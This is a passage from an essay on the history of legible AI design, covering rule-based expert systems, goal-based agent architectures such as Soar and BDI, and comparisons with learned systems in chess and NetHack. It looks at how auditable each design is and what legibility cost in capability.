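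Digital also had to train people for this work. It set up a group of 12, including five people to maintain and develop the program. Each of the five needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language. Polit, writing from inside Digital in *R1 And Beyond*, adds that the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over the program. Digital later gave its new AI engineers a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

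Bobrow and colleagues estimated that turning the prototype into a product took more than 50 person-years, during which R1 grew from about 700 to 3,500 rules. That is fewer than five new rules per person-month, compared with more than 80 for McDermott's first prototype. The comparison is rough, since the later work included testing, corrections and component data, but it shows that a quick prototype can be a misleading guide to the effort a product will take. They attributed about half of the added rules to refining what R1 already did, and the rest to new types of computer and new tasks, such as planning the floor layout.

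For Digital, the labour was still worth paying for. R1 configured more than 97% of the orders for VAX-11 systems faster, more accurately and more consistently than the staff had. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of university teaching notes, reports an estimated saving of $25 million a year. The notes do not give the basis for this figure, so it deserves some caution. But even at $100,000 per person-year, 50 person-years would cost $5 million, or a fifth of one year's claimed saving.

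Computing time was a smaller problem. In August 1980, R1 needed about 15 minutes of processor time for an average order, and Digital wanted less than two. Digital decided to use a faster programming language to rebuild the software that ran the rules, and timing studies suggested that this would cut the average to about 1.5 minutes. As with STRIPS, most of the delay came from the implementation, and Digital could reduce it without making the rules less readable.

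Legibility also accounts for only part of the labour. Digital kept changing its products, and any program that configured them would have needed the new information. Legibility added the requirement that trained people extract this knowledge from experts and write it as rules that worked with all the existing ones. Learning from examples could avoid much of that work, though the result was usually less readable.

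Digital had advantages that few other organisations shared: a large volume of similar orders, experts on its own staff and a clear way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. In the boom that followed, commercial investment in expert systems reached roughly $1 billion a year (Senator, 2026, *Implications for AI Research*). Several companies sold "shells", expert systems with the rules left out. The market for shells did not last, because the reasoning software cost little compared with the knowledge, which customers still had to acquire.

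### Brittleness

Even a well-maintained rule base covered only the situations its builders had thought of. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not detect their own limits. A brittle system may perform well on familiar cases but fail abruptly on one that is slightly different.

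McCarthy's example was MYCIN, which would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else if a doctor told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended, because cholera causes severe diarrhoea that needs its own treatment. MYCIN had rules about bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics but no concept of illness or death, so it could not infer that curing the infection was useless if the patient did not survive.

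MYCIN sometimes failed more safely. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and if a user entered the bacterium that causes it, MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response". The cholera case is more dangerous because the program gives an answer that looks like any other.

The cholera example also complicates the idea that legibility makes errors easy to catch. If the doctor had asked MYCIN to justify its recommendation, it would have displayed the rules that led to tetracycline, and each of them might have been medically sound. The record could pass all three tests, since it would be readable and complete and would drive the decision. The fault was in knowledge that MYCIN had never had, and a reader would notice the gap only by already knowing how to treat cholera. McCarthy thought that a physician presumably would know, and that MYCIN did reasonably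 well as long as its user had common sense and understood the program's limits.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, found a different problem when he tried to use its rules for teaching. The rules could produce good advice, but they were a poor guide to how a doctor thinks. Clancey had built a tutoring program, GUIDON, on MYCIN's knowledge base, and it was running by early 1979, according to his paper *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*.

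Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that one of the first rules to puzzle him was a very simple one against giving tetracycline to young children. In April 1975 he wrote an essay asking why the rule was so difficult to understand. It states an age and a drug but omits the reason, which is that tetracycline builds up in growing bones and teeth and can stain the teeth permanently. Without the reason, a student cannot judge when an exception might be justified, such as for a life-threatening infection that no other drug would treat.

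Clancey developed this into a general criticism in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). He argued that MYCIN's rules left three kinds of knowledge implicit. Support knowledge is the medical justification for a rule. Strategic knowledge is the plan for approaching a diagnosis, such as which possibilities to consider first. Structural knowledge is how diseases, findings and rules relate to each other.

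Some of this missing knowledge was hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. One meningitis rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it checked whether the patient was an alcoholic. MYCIN worked through the conditions in order, so it would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. The people who wrote the rule knew that the question would be absurd, but they did not record this in the rule, so the age limit looked like another piece of medical evidence. Swapping the two conditions would have left the rule's logic unchanged but made MYCIN ask about alcoholism in small children.

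MYCIN therefore fails the second test, completeness. The strategy behind the order of the conditions affected what the program asked and when, but it did not appear in the record in a form that a reader could recognise. The medical reasons for the rules were also missing, but they had influenced only the people who wrote the rules. The program never used them, so strictly speaking their absence did not make its record of its own decision incomplete. An auditor would still want them, because WHY could show that MYCIN had followed its tetracycline rule but not whether the rule was a good one.

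Clancey's remedy was a successor program, NEOMYCIN, in which he separated the strategy for diagnosis from the medical facts and wrote the strategy out explicitly, so that the program could explain it too. This made the design more legible but required people to write more by hand.

Writing down deeper knowledge could also make a program slower. Bobrow and colleagues called MYCIN "shallow" because it linked symptoms to diseases through short chains of rules, with no model of how a disease causes its symptoms. They contrasted it with "deep" systems such as SOPHIE, which reasoned from basic principles about how electronic devices work and could use the same knowledge to predict a device's behaviour and to find a fault. Deep systems could in principle justify much more of their reasoning, but they took very small steps towards a solution, and in 1986 they were usually too slow for large practical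 problems. Here the slowness does seem to come from the explicit knowledge itself, since a long chain of reasoning takes more work than a rule of thumb that skips to the answer.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought that brittleness and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck had the same cause, and that the solution was to write down far more knowledge. He started the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas. In their 1986 paper *CYC: Using Common Sense Knowledge to Overcome Brittleness and Knowledge Acquisition Bottlenecks*, Lenat, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd observed that people rarely fail abruptly when they meet something unexpected, because they fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy with something from another field. An expert system can do neither, because it contains no knowledge outside its speciality.

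A program with enough general knowledge might have avoided the cholera mistake. It would have needed facts such as that a treatment is meant to keep the patient alive, that a cure is useless if the patient dies first, and that severe fluid loss can kill within days. These facts are so obvious that no medical expert would think to mention them, so an ordinary knowledge engineer would probably never collect them.

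Lenat and his co-authors also argued that common sense would ease the bottleneck of entering knowledge by hand. Machine learning and language understanding had been expected to reduce this work, but in their view neither could scale up without a large base of knowledge about the world, which people would have to write by hand. They expected each new fact to be easier to add after that, because the program could relate it to what it already had, and eventually the program could learn much of the rest by reading.

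The Cyc project lasted four decades. Yuxi Liu's *Cyc: Obituary for the greatest monument to logical AGI*, a critical history from 2025, puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. An assertion is a single fact or rule in Cyc's formal language, and many are much simpler than a rule in R1, so the two systems' costs per item are not comparable.

Cyc produced working applications. At the Cleveland Clinic, for example, it helped medical researchers query a patient database in ordinary English. It could also justify its conclusions step by step, using the assertions it had used to reach them. But it never reached the point of learning mostly for itself, and Liu concludes that the project failed at its main aim. Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to continue the work, kept most of it private and published few results on standard tests, so outsiders have had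 little evidence for comparing Cyc with its rivals.

Lenat defended the approach to the end of his life. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, which he wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in 2023, lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have. The first is explanation, which means that a system should be able to trace the reasoning behind its answer and identify where each piece of knowledge came from. Lenat and Marcus argued that language models fell well short on this and most of the other abilities, and that Cyc already had many of them to some degree. They proposed combining the two, with language models supplying some of the knowledge that people had been writing by hand.

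They also described how Cycorp made Cyc fast enough. Cyc's formal language could express complicated statements, including beliefs about other people's beliefs, but general reasoning in such a language is extremely slow. Cycorp's engineers therefore wrote more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules, each of which handled one common type of problem quickly. The modules avoided some of the computation that a rich, readable language requires, but writing them took more human labour.

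Cyc cost little compared with recent investment in AI. Liu puts its cost at $200 million over 40 years, while Senator cites an estimate that companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024 alone, over a thousand times as much. The $200 million would have been easy to justify if the project had delivered the general common sense that Lenat expected. The larger problem was that people kept writing knowledge for Cyc without a clear sign of how much more it needed. R1's maintainers could count the orders it got wrong, but Cyc's developers had no comparable list of cases against which to check common sense.

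Some researchers still want a shared store of explicit knowledge. More than 50 of them discussed the idea at a 2025 workshop. *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* reports their conclusion that one promising path is to build an open infrastructure for sharing knowledge modules and using them in practical applications.

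## Agent architectures with explicit goals, 1983 to 2005

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began to develop Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s, partly in the hope that a program could ease the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck by writing some of its own rules. Soar is an agent architecture, a fixed framework for storing goals and choosing actions, to which developers add the knowledge for a particular task. ACT-R and the belief-desire-intention agents, two other influential designs of the period, also kept their goals in readable form.

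### How Soar turns an impasse into a rule

Soar holds its current goals and facts in a working memory, and its long-term knowledge in production rules. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) describes how it makes a decision. Every rule that matches the working memory fires, adding facts or preferences, such as "this move is better than that one". When no more rules can fire, Soar uses a fixed procedure to choose based on the preferences. If the preferences are incomplete or contradictory, Soar reaches an impasse and opens a subgoal to resolve it.

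In the three-block problem behind the Sussman anomaly, for example, the goals are to have A on B and B on C. Suppose C has just been moved to the table, and Soar's rules propose two moves, A onto B and B onto C, but no rule prefers either.

1. Soar opens a subgoal, which is to choose between the two moves.
2. Working on that subgoal, it tries each move on a copy of the situation. Moving A first leads to a position that it would have to undo, while moving B first leaves only one more move.
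3. It records a preference for moving B. This settles the choice, so the subgoal disappears.
4. It traces back through the rules that fired to find which facts from outside the subgoal the result depended on. It then stores a new rule with those facts as conditions and the preference as the conclusion.

The new rule might read "if x must go on y, and y must go on z, and both moves are possible, prefer to move y". The next time Soar is in this position, the rule fires and no impasse occurs. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) called this process chunking and proposed it as a general way to learn from pursuing goals. The learned rules are called chunks.

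While Soar runs, an auditor can read its stack of goals, the impasse that led to each one, and the state and action it is considering. *SOAR*, an early description of the architecture, prints such a trace for the eight-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a frame. The stack includes goals about deciding as well as goals about the world, so the auditor can see which decisions Soar could not make immediately. Soar also uses this record to choose its actions, so if the auditor deletes the preference for moving B and the rule that produces it, Soar will reach the impasse again.

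Learning makes this record less informative. Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992) studied Dispatcher-Soar, which worked out how to get messages to the right people in an organisation. It needed 3,143 decisions to solve its first problem, but would have needed only four to solve the same problem again, because a chunk would have supplied the answer. The shorter record would be accurate, but it would omit the reasoning behind the chunk, much as MYCIN's tetracycline rule omitted the medical reason. An auditor would need the trace from the first attempt to see that reasoning.

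### When learned rules slow a program down

A program has to check whether each rule applies, and a rule that rarely applies can cost more time than it saves. Steven Minton called this the utility problem. He met it in PRODIGY, a planner similar to STRIPS that learned rules about which goals and actions to try first. Lecture notes on *Explanation-Based Learning* give his measure:

Utility = (average saving × frequency of application) − average matching cost

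Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds when it applies, applies once in every 20 checks, and takes 15 milliseconds to check. The average saving per check is 10 milliseconds, so the program loses an average of 5 milliseconds each time it checks the rule.

Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, made PRODIGY more selective about what it learned. PRODIGY also monitored its rules in use and discarded any that took more time to apply than they appeared to save. According to Zito-Wolf's 1991 review of Minton's book, *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With these it solved problems two to three times faster than before, close to its speed with rules written by people. In these tests, then, readable rules made PRODIGY faster and also saved people the work of writing rules by hand.

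The gain did not extend to every kind of problem. *COMPOSER* (Gratch and DeJong, 1992) tested PRODIGY in a domain called BIN-WORLD, where it took 346 seconds to solve 100 problems without learning and more than 6,000 seconds with its learned rules. PRODIGY had used a single example to estimate how much time each rule would save, and had ignored how the rules affected each other.

Oren Etzioni had argued in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990) that PRODIGY's success depended on finding nonrecursive explanations, in which no fact depends on another fact of the same kind. Gratch and DeJong tried keeping only rules with such explanations, but BIN-WORLD still took more than 6,000 seconds. Their own system, COMPOSER, added a rule only when statistics from many problems showed with 90% confidence that it would help. It found no such rule in BIN-WORLD, so its solving time there stayed at 346 seconds. COMPOSER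 did better than the other methods in the two remaining domains, but it needed extra training time to collect its statistics.

### Expensive chunks

Tambe and colleagues found that even a few learned rules could slow Soar down. They measured Soar on eight tasks before and after it learned rules through chunking. In the table, a speedup below 1 means that Soar spent more time matching rules after chunking.

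| Task | Rules learned | Reduction in actions | Overall speedup in matching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 times | 10.27 |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.1 times | 5.22 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2 times | 5.16 |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.1 times | 5.04 |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.5 times | 0.99 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5 times | 0.85 |
| 2-Queens | 3 | 5.2 times | 0.32 |
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 times | 0.25 |

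Chunking greatly reduced the number of actions in every task. In the magic square task, though, each action took about 25 times as long, so Soar was four times slower after learning just five rules. Tambe and colleagues found chunks that were slow to match in only four of the several dozen tasks in Soar's history, the four at the bottom of the table.

The variables in the rules caused this. If a rule matches ten-step routes on a map where each point leads to three others, the program may have to follow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, partial routes to find every match. In the worst case, matching a single rule is NP-hard.

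Tambe and colleagues solved the problem by restricting the language so that matching time could grow only in proportion to the length of a rule. Developers then had to describe some tasks less naturally. They could no longer write a direct statement such as "B is connected to C, D and E", because it gave the matcher several possibilities to explore. This is a fairly clear case of legibility reducing capability, since the rules were slow because they were general and explicit, and making them reliably fast limited what they could express.

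### Matching a hundred thousand rules

Large numbers of rules can also slow a program down, even when each rule takes little computation. Dispatcher-Soar began with 1,819 rules and learned another 10,112 while solving 200 problems. Doorenbos and colleagues were surprised to find that the effort of matching rules did not increase. However, the total time per decision rose from about 1.28 to 1.75 seconds, and they could not yet explain why.

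Robert Doorenbos later studied much larger rule sets. *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (Doorenbos, 1993) includes a system that learned 113,938 rules, more than any other production system at the time. In his thesis, *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* (Doorenbos, 1995), he tested seven Soar systems that each learned at least 100,000 rules. They used Rete, one of the best matching algorithms available, which saves time by storing partial matches and sharing work between rules that have conditions in common. Even so, matching time grew in proportion to the number of rules.

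Much of this time was wasted because Rete tried to combine each new fact with partial matches of a rule's earlier conditions, even when there were none. Doorenbos's improved algorithm, Rete/UL, disconnects that part of the network until there is something to combine. With 100,000 rules, it matched about a hundred times faster than Rete. The table shows the total processor time, in seconds, that each system took to solve a set of test problems.

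| System | Rete, before learning | Rete, after learning | Rete/UL, before learning | Rete/UL, after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler | 805 | 1,641 | 756 | 175 |
| Dispatcher | 2,330 | 3,253 | 1,950 | 574 |
| Merle | 1,256 | 13,278 | 959 | 624 |
| Sched | 343 | 5,531 | 276 | 214 |
| Radar | 41 | 1,614 | 32 | 153 |
| SCA-Fixed | 55 | 2,678 | 55 | 67 |
| SCA-Random | 57 | 2,254 | 55 | 113 |

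Learning slowed all seven systems when they used Rete, in one case by a factor of 49. With Rete/UL, learning made the first four 1.3 to 4.3 times faster. It still slowed the other three, but their learning was meant to make their classifications more accurate. The result for Assembler, which planned the assembly of circuit boards, is the least general because its test problems also appeared in its training. Assembler was supposed to get faster at boards it had already seen.

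Most of the slowdown therefore came from the algorithm, and Doorenbos removed that part of the slowdown without making any rule harder to read. But he conjectured that no algorithm can guarantee fast matching for every rule set if rules can test any combination of features.

A large rule set is hard to audit even when it runs quickly. Dispatcher-Soar fired about 20 rules per decision on average, so it probably fired rules more than 60,000 times to solve the first problem. An auditor could look up any one firing but would need software to find the few that mattered.

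### ACT-R and the goals people forget

ACT-R is also built on production rules, but the psychologist John Anderson developed it at Carnegie Mellon to model the human mind. Anderson (1993) traced the standard account of problem solving to Newell and Simon, and thought this research could help teach complex skills such as geometry proofs and programming.

The 1990s versions of ACT-R worked on one goal at a time. At each step, ACT-R found the rules that matched the current goal and fired only one, usually the one with the highest PG − C. P is the estimated probability that the rule will lead to the goal, G is the value of the goal, and C is the expected cost. If G is 20, a rule with P = 0.9 and C = 5 scores 13, and beats a rule with P = 0.6 and C = 2, which scores 10. The chosen rule could retrieve a fact from memory, take an action, or set a new goal.

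An auditor can read the current goal, the matching rules and their scores. The scores are less informative than the rules because they mostly summarise past successes and effort. ACT-R also adds random noise to the scores, so it sometimes picks a lower-scoring rule.

ACT-R originally kept its unfinished goals on a stack and could always retrieve them perfectly, which people cannot do. Anderson and Douglass (2001) found that when people solving the Tower of Hanoi returned to an earlier goal, it took time and led to errors, as recalling any other memory does. Altmann and Trafton (2002) showed that a model without a stack could account for human performance on the puzzle. In their model, goals fade with time and older goals interfere with newer ones, so a person needs time to fix a new goal in mind and often needs a cue to resume an old one.

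ACT-R's developers replaced the stack with a single slot for the current goal. Earlier goals went into ordinary memory, where each item has an activation that falls with time. For an item used only once, t seconds ago, and with no cues to help, the usual formula is:

activation = ln(t^−0.5)

Retrieval time is proportional to e^(−activation), which here equals the square root of t. Retrieving a goal after 100 seconds therefore takes five times as long as after four seconds. If the activation is too low, ACT-R fails to retrieve the goal.

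These findings concern human minds. A perfect goal stack was a defect in ACT-R because it kept the model from making the mistakes people make. The findings do not show that a stack makes an agent perform badly, and a developer who wants a reliable agent has no reason to make it forget its goals.

### Belief-desire-intention agents

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents take their name from an account of human action by the philosopher Michael Bratman. He argued that intentions save people from constant deliberation. Someone who has decided to catch the 8.15 train can pack without continuing to ask whether it would be better to drive.

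Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky applied similar ideas in the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which they described in 1987 at SRI International, the successor to the institute where STRIPS was built. A PRS agent has a set of beliefs, a set of goals and a library of plans that developers have written. Each plan states which goal or event it is for and the conditions in which it is suitable. The agent repeats four steps:

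1. It updates its beliefs with new observations.
2. It finds the plans that fit a current goal or event and whose conditions hold.
3. It selects one of them and adds it to its intentions, the plans it has committed itself to.
4. It carries out the next step of an intention, which may be an action or a new subgoal.

Suppose a pressure reading on a fuel tank suddenly falls. If a second sensor still gives a normal reading, the agent can use a plan for ignoring the faulty sensor. If both readings have fallen, it can use a plan for closing a valve. The agent can choose between these plans almost at once, whereas STRIPS would have searched for a sequence of actions. It can also respond to another alarm before it has finished the plan. But somebody must have written a suitable plan in advance.

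Committing to a plan can hurt an agent's performance if the world changes. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested agents in a simulated grid where opportunities appeared and disappeared. They compared "bold" agents, which finished a plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" agents, which reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because they wasted less time deliberating, but cautious agents did better when it changed quickly.

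An auditor can read a BDI agent's beliefs, its goals, the plan it has chosen, the conditions that made the plan suitable, and the step it has reached. Changing a sensor reading that those conditions depend on can make the agent choose a different plan. The record may not show why the agent preferred one suitable plan to another, since some systems take the first on the list. It also usually omits the developer's reasons for writing a plan a particular way, the same kind of gap that Clancey found in MYCIN's rules.

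### Simulated pilots, shuttle faults and arriving aircraft

The largest test of Soar was TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated military aircraft. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that it could carry out most of the missions that the US military flies in fixed-wing aircraft. In the Synthetic Theater of War exercise of 1997, it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft, making 722 scheduled flights in 48 continuous hours. The simulated pilots coordinated with people and each other, and could accept new orders in flight.

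TacAir-Soar had about 5,200 rules at the time of the exercise, after roughly five years of development. People wrote them by hand, so Soar's ability to learn had not removed the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. The exercise showed that an agent with explicit goals could keep up with a large simulation in real time. It did not compare TacAir-Soar with an opaque agent flying the same missions, so it did not measure how much capability the legible design gave up.

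TacAir-Soar pilots could also answer questions about their decisions after a mission, using W. Lewis Johnson's Debrief (1994). Debrief recreated the situation in which a pilot had made a decision, then changed details to find out which ones had affected it. This method is similar to the lapse date experiment, and it gives much better evidence of why the pilot acted than an explanation that merely sounds plausible.

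Researchers applied PRS early on to the space shuttle's reaction control system, the small thrusters that turn the shuttle in orbit. They encoded NASA's malfunction procedures as plans and tested PRS on simulated faults such as leaks and failed sensors. NASA had already written these procedures for astronauts and flight controllers, so much of the work of collecting expert knowledge was done. A readable design probably takes the least extra work in jobs like this, where people already follow written procedures.

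OASIS, a BDI system for air traffic at Sydney airport, helped controllers decide the landing order of aircraft. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes one agent for each arriving aircraft, with others to predict the wind and coordinate the sequence. As many as 70 or 80 agents ran at once. In trials, OASIS used live radar data and ran alongside the existing system.

BDI agents may have reduced development work compared with ordinary programming. Benfield, Hendrickson and Galanti (2006) reported that using BDI agents raised developers' productivity by an average of 350% in complex business applications. All three worked for a company that sold BDI software, so the figure deserves caution. But some gain is plausible, because a developer can add a plan for a new situation without rewriting existing ones.

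### The case against explicit plans

Some researchers thought that agents should not rely on explicit plans. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that a robot that builds a model of the world and plans from it will be too slow, and its model will soon be wrong. He preferred to have the robot check its surroundings again, since the world is "its own best model".

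From 1986, Brooks built robots from layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. A low layer might keep the robot from hitting things while a higher one made it explore. The higher layer could override the lower one, but no part of the robot held a complete plan. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, wandered through offices collecting empty drinks cans.

Philip Agre and David Chapman made a similar case with Pengi (1987), a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. The bees move unpredictably and the screen may hold hundreds of objects, so a detailed plan could be out of date before the program finished it. Pengi reacted to whatever mattered at the moment, such as "the bee that is chasing me", without making plans or keeping a full list of bees and their positions.

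In *What Are Plans For?* (1990), Agre and Chapman argued that people find plans useful as advice, which they interpret as they go along, whereas a planning program executes a plan as a list of instructions. If an agent uses its plan only as advice, the plan has less control over its behaviour, so an auditor who reads the plan knows less about what the agent will do.

Designs like these are also harder to audit. An engineer can read the wiring of each behaviour in Herbert, but the robot's memory contains no explicit goal of finding a can. An observer has to infer the goal from what the robot does, which is manageable with a few behaviours but gets harder as more are added.

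The critique is strong against agents that plan everything from scratch, as STRIPS did, but much weaker against explicit goals in general. PRS and TacAir-Soar had readable goals, but they chose among prepared responses and could change course when the situation changed. In 1991, the philosopher David Kirsh also objected that reacting to the immediate surroundings is not enough for tasks that depend on things the agent cannot see. For example, a robot that must return a key by five o'clock needs to store the deadline.

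### Layers of planning and reaction

By the 1990s, many roboticists had settled on layered architectures that combine planning with reaction. In a common version, the bottom layer runs fast control loops, such as one that steers around obstacles. The middle layer chooses which loops to run and tries another method if one fails. The top layer plans further ahead and can take seconds or minutes, because the lower layers keep the robot safe meanwhile.

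NASA tested a design of this kind in space in May 1999, when a program called Remote Agent controlled the Deep Space 1 probe. The program included a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a system that diagnosed faults from an explicit model of the spacecraft. During the test, the executive stopped responding because two of its processes were each waiting for the other. Engineers on the ground identified the cause, and Remote Agent later achieved all the goals of the experiment. The fault was in the timing of the code that ran the plans, so nobody could have found it by reading the plans alone.

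Layered architectures keep planning practical by having the readable plan control only part of an agent's behaviour. If a robot swerves on its way to the kitchen and knocks over a vase, its plan will show that it was going to the kitchen and why. To explain the swerve, an auditor would need the sensor readings and control signals from the bottom layer.

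## Readable and learned systems compared on the same tasks, 1997 to 2026

The tests of MYCIN and TacAir-Soar did not compare them with unreadable programs. Such comparisons have become easier since the late 1990s, because programs that learn from data have become good enough to compete with programs written by hand. The results vary widely by task.

### The bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

The best-known argument that hand-built designs will lose is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards), saw the same pattern throughout the history of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a more general method eventually overtakes the program by using far more computing. He thought two methods, search and learning, could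 keep improving as computing got cheaper.

One of his examples is a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Entrants who used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to those who used statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, and later discarded these for neural networks that learned what to look for.

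Sutton's chess example is weaker evidence against legible agents than it first appears. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, and learning played little part. Search is explicit, so a person can follow any line of moves the program considered. Sutton was arguing against building human knowledge into programs, whereas legibility by design only requires that people can read whatever drives the behaviour. Built-in human knowledge and legibility have usually gone together because most of the knowledge that people can read in a program is knowledge they wrote into it.

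Rodney Brooks disagreed with Sutton, even though he had built robots that worked without explicit plans. In *A Better Lesson*, published within about a week, he replied that learning moves human effort elsewhere rather than removing it. The networks that label images work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. People also choose the network's structure, organise its training and label the examples. Brooks considered labelling a way of building in knowledge, like writing a rule. He wanted researchers to count all the resources a solution uses, including computing and electricity, and noted that a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20.

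Sutton and Brooks can both be right about the same system, and in chess they probably are, because Sutton's claim is mainly about which design eventually performs best and Brooks's is about what it takes to reach that performance.

### Chess after the hand-written evaluation

Stockfish is a free chess engine and one of the strongest in the world. It chooses a move by searching through possible moves and replies and scoring the resulting positions with an evaluation function. Until 2020, people could read both the search and the evaluation function.

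The search method is called alpha-beta. Suppose Stockfish has found that move A leaves it slightly ahead, even after the opponent's best reply. It then considers move B and finds that the opponent can reply by winning a knight. It can reject B without looking at the opponent's other replies, because B is already worse than A. This saves so much work that the engine can look many moves further ahead.

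Experts wrote Stockfish's original evaluation function from chess concepts, such as king safety, and the developers tuned it by playing large numbers of test games. An engineer who disliked a move could follow the line Stockfish had calculated, look at the final position, and see how much each concept contributed to its score.

In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network that could do the scoring instead. They trained it on millions of positions that an engine had already evaluated by searching ahead. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two large tests against the hand-written function. With one processor thread per engine, the version with the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, a lead of 92.8 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. With eight threads and twice as much time, the lead was 89.5 points.

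A lead of d Elo points means that the stronger side can expect this share of the available points, counting a draw as half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 92.8-point Elo advantage corresponds to an expected score of 63%. Stockfish 12, the first full release with the network, typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 11, although the developers had also tuned the rest of the engine to suit the network.

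The gap then widened. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that quotes the project's documentation, reports that the hand-written function was about 250 Elo points behind the network by the time the developers removed it in August 2023. A lead of that size gives the engine with the network an expected score of 81%. The gap looks larger when measured in computing time. If doubling an engine's thinking time adds 60 points, which is plausible for fast games, the readable version would have needed about three times as long to keep up in 2020 and about 18 times as long in 2023.

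Stockfish still uses an explicit search, so an engineer can see which line it predicts and what score it gives the final position. The engineer can no longer break that score down into concepts that explain why one position scores higher than another.

Sutton's pattern fits this history, since a learned function replaced one that experts had refined for years. Brooks's point about human ingenuity also holds. The network is fast enough for an ordinary processor because its designers noticed that a typical chess move changes only a little of the input, and built the network so that only the affected parts need recalculating. They first did this for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their work did not give the engine reasons that a chess player could read.

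### NetHack and the lead that hand-written bots lost

NetHack is a computer game from the 1980s in which a player explores a dungeon of around 50 levels, retrieves an amulet and escapes with it. The dungeon is newly generated for each game, and a player whose character dies has to start again. A winning game can take tens of thousands of actions or more.

A competition at the 2021 NeurIPS machine learning conference set hand-written programs against learned ones at the game NetHack. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, report that hand-written "symbolic" bots took the top three places. The best one had a median score nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track. That neural-track entry was itself a hybrid, in which hand-written rules decided what to do and a neural network took over for fighting. Piterbarg, Pinto and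 Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, put the symbolic lead at more than four times, perhaps because they compared the bots with fully neural agents.

The winner, AutoAscend, worked from a set of strategies that its authors had written in code. The strategy for exploring a level gave way to combat when a monster appeared, and combat gave way to emergency healing when the character was close to death. In a fight, AutoAscend scored 34 possible actions and took the one with the highest score. For food, it had three rules:

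- Eat fresh, safe corpses until full.
- If there are none, eat stored rations when hungry.
- If fainting from hunger, pray, but at most once every 500 turns.

Hambro and colleagues thought the bots won because programmers could easily use their knowledge of the game to write down strategies like these. A learning agent had to discover them from rare, delayed rewards, and there was no good way to give it the advice that players had collected on the NetHack wiki. One neural team trained each of its agents for 10 billion steps, using 16 graphics processors, and still finished well behind.

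The legible bots led by a wide margin but still played badly. AutoAscend's median score of 5,300 was barely above beginner level, and no entry came close to winning the game. Some teams also put points ahead of progress, for example by keeping weak characters on the first level, where they were safe from dangerous monsters but often starved.

Piterbarg and colleagues then recorded which strategy the winning bot was following as it played, and trained neural agents on the recordings. Their best agent beat earlier fully neural agents by 127% when it learned only from recordings, and by 25% when it could also practise in the game. It still lost to the best bots, and they found that a larger network and more training would not be enough to close the gap.

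Language models did little better at first. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* benchmark page scores models on progression, which is based on how often human players who got as far as the model did went on to win. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best average among the early models, at 1.57%. The models knew plenty about NetHack but had trouble applying that knowledge over thousands of moves.

In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), GPT-5 got more than twice as far, for about an eighth of the price, when it could call on readable skills written as code instead of having to choose every basic action itself. It reached 4.64% on average at a cost of $6.44 a game with the skills, compared with 1.78% at $50.41 without them.

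Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, gave language-model agents a complete log of events, including a summary of the agent's plan at each step, and let them search it with code. These agents also benefited from the record, scoring up to 2.2 times as high on NetHack as the same kind of agent without the log. Their best single game reached 25.7%, compared with 20.6% for the previous best published game. When the log was carried over through a series of five games, the best game reached 40.8%. The agents used the log to decide what to do, so it was more than an activity record for auditors. However, it did not capture the model's full reasoning, since a summary can leave out what determined the choice.

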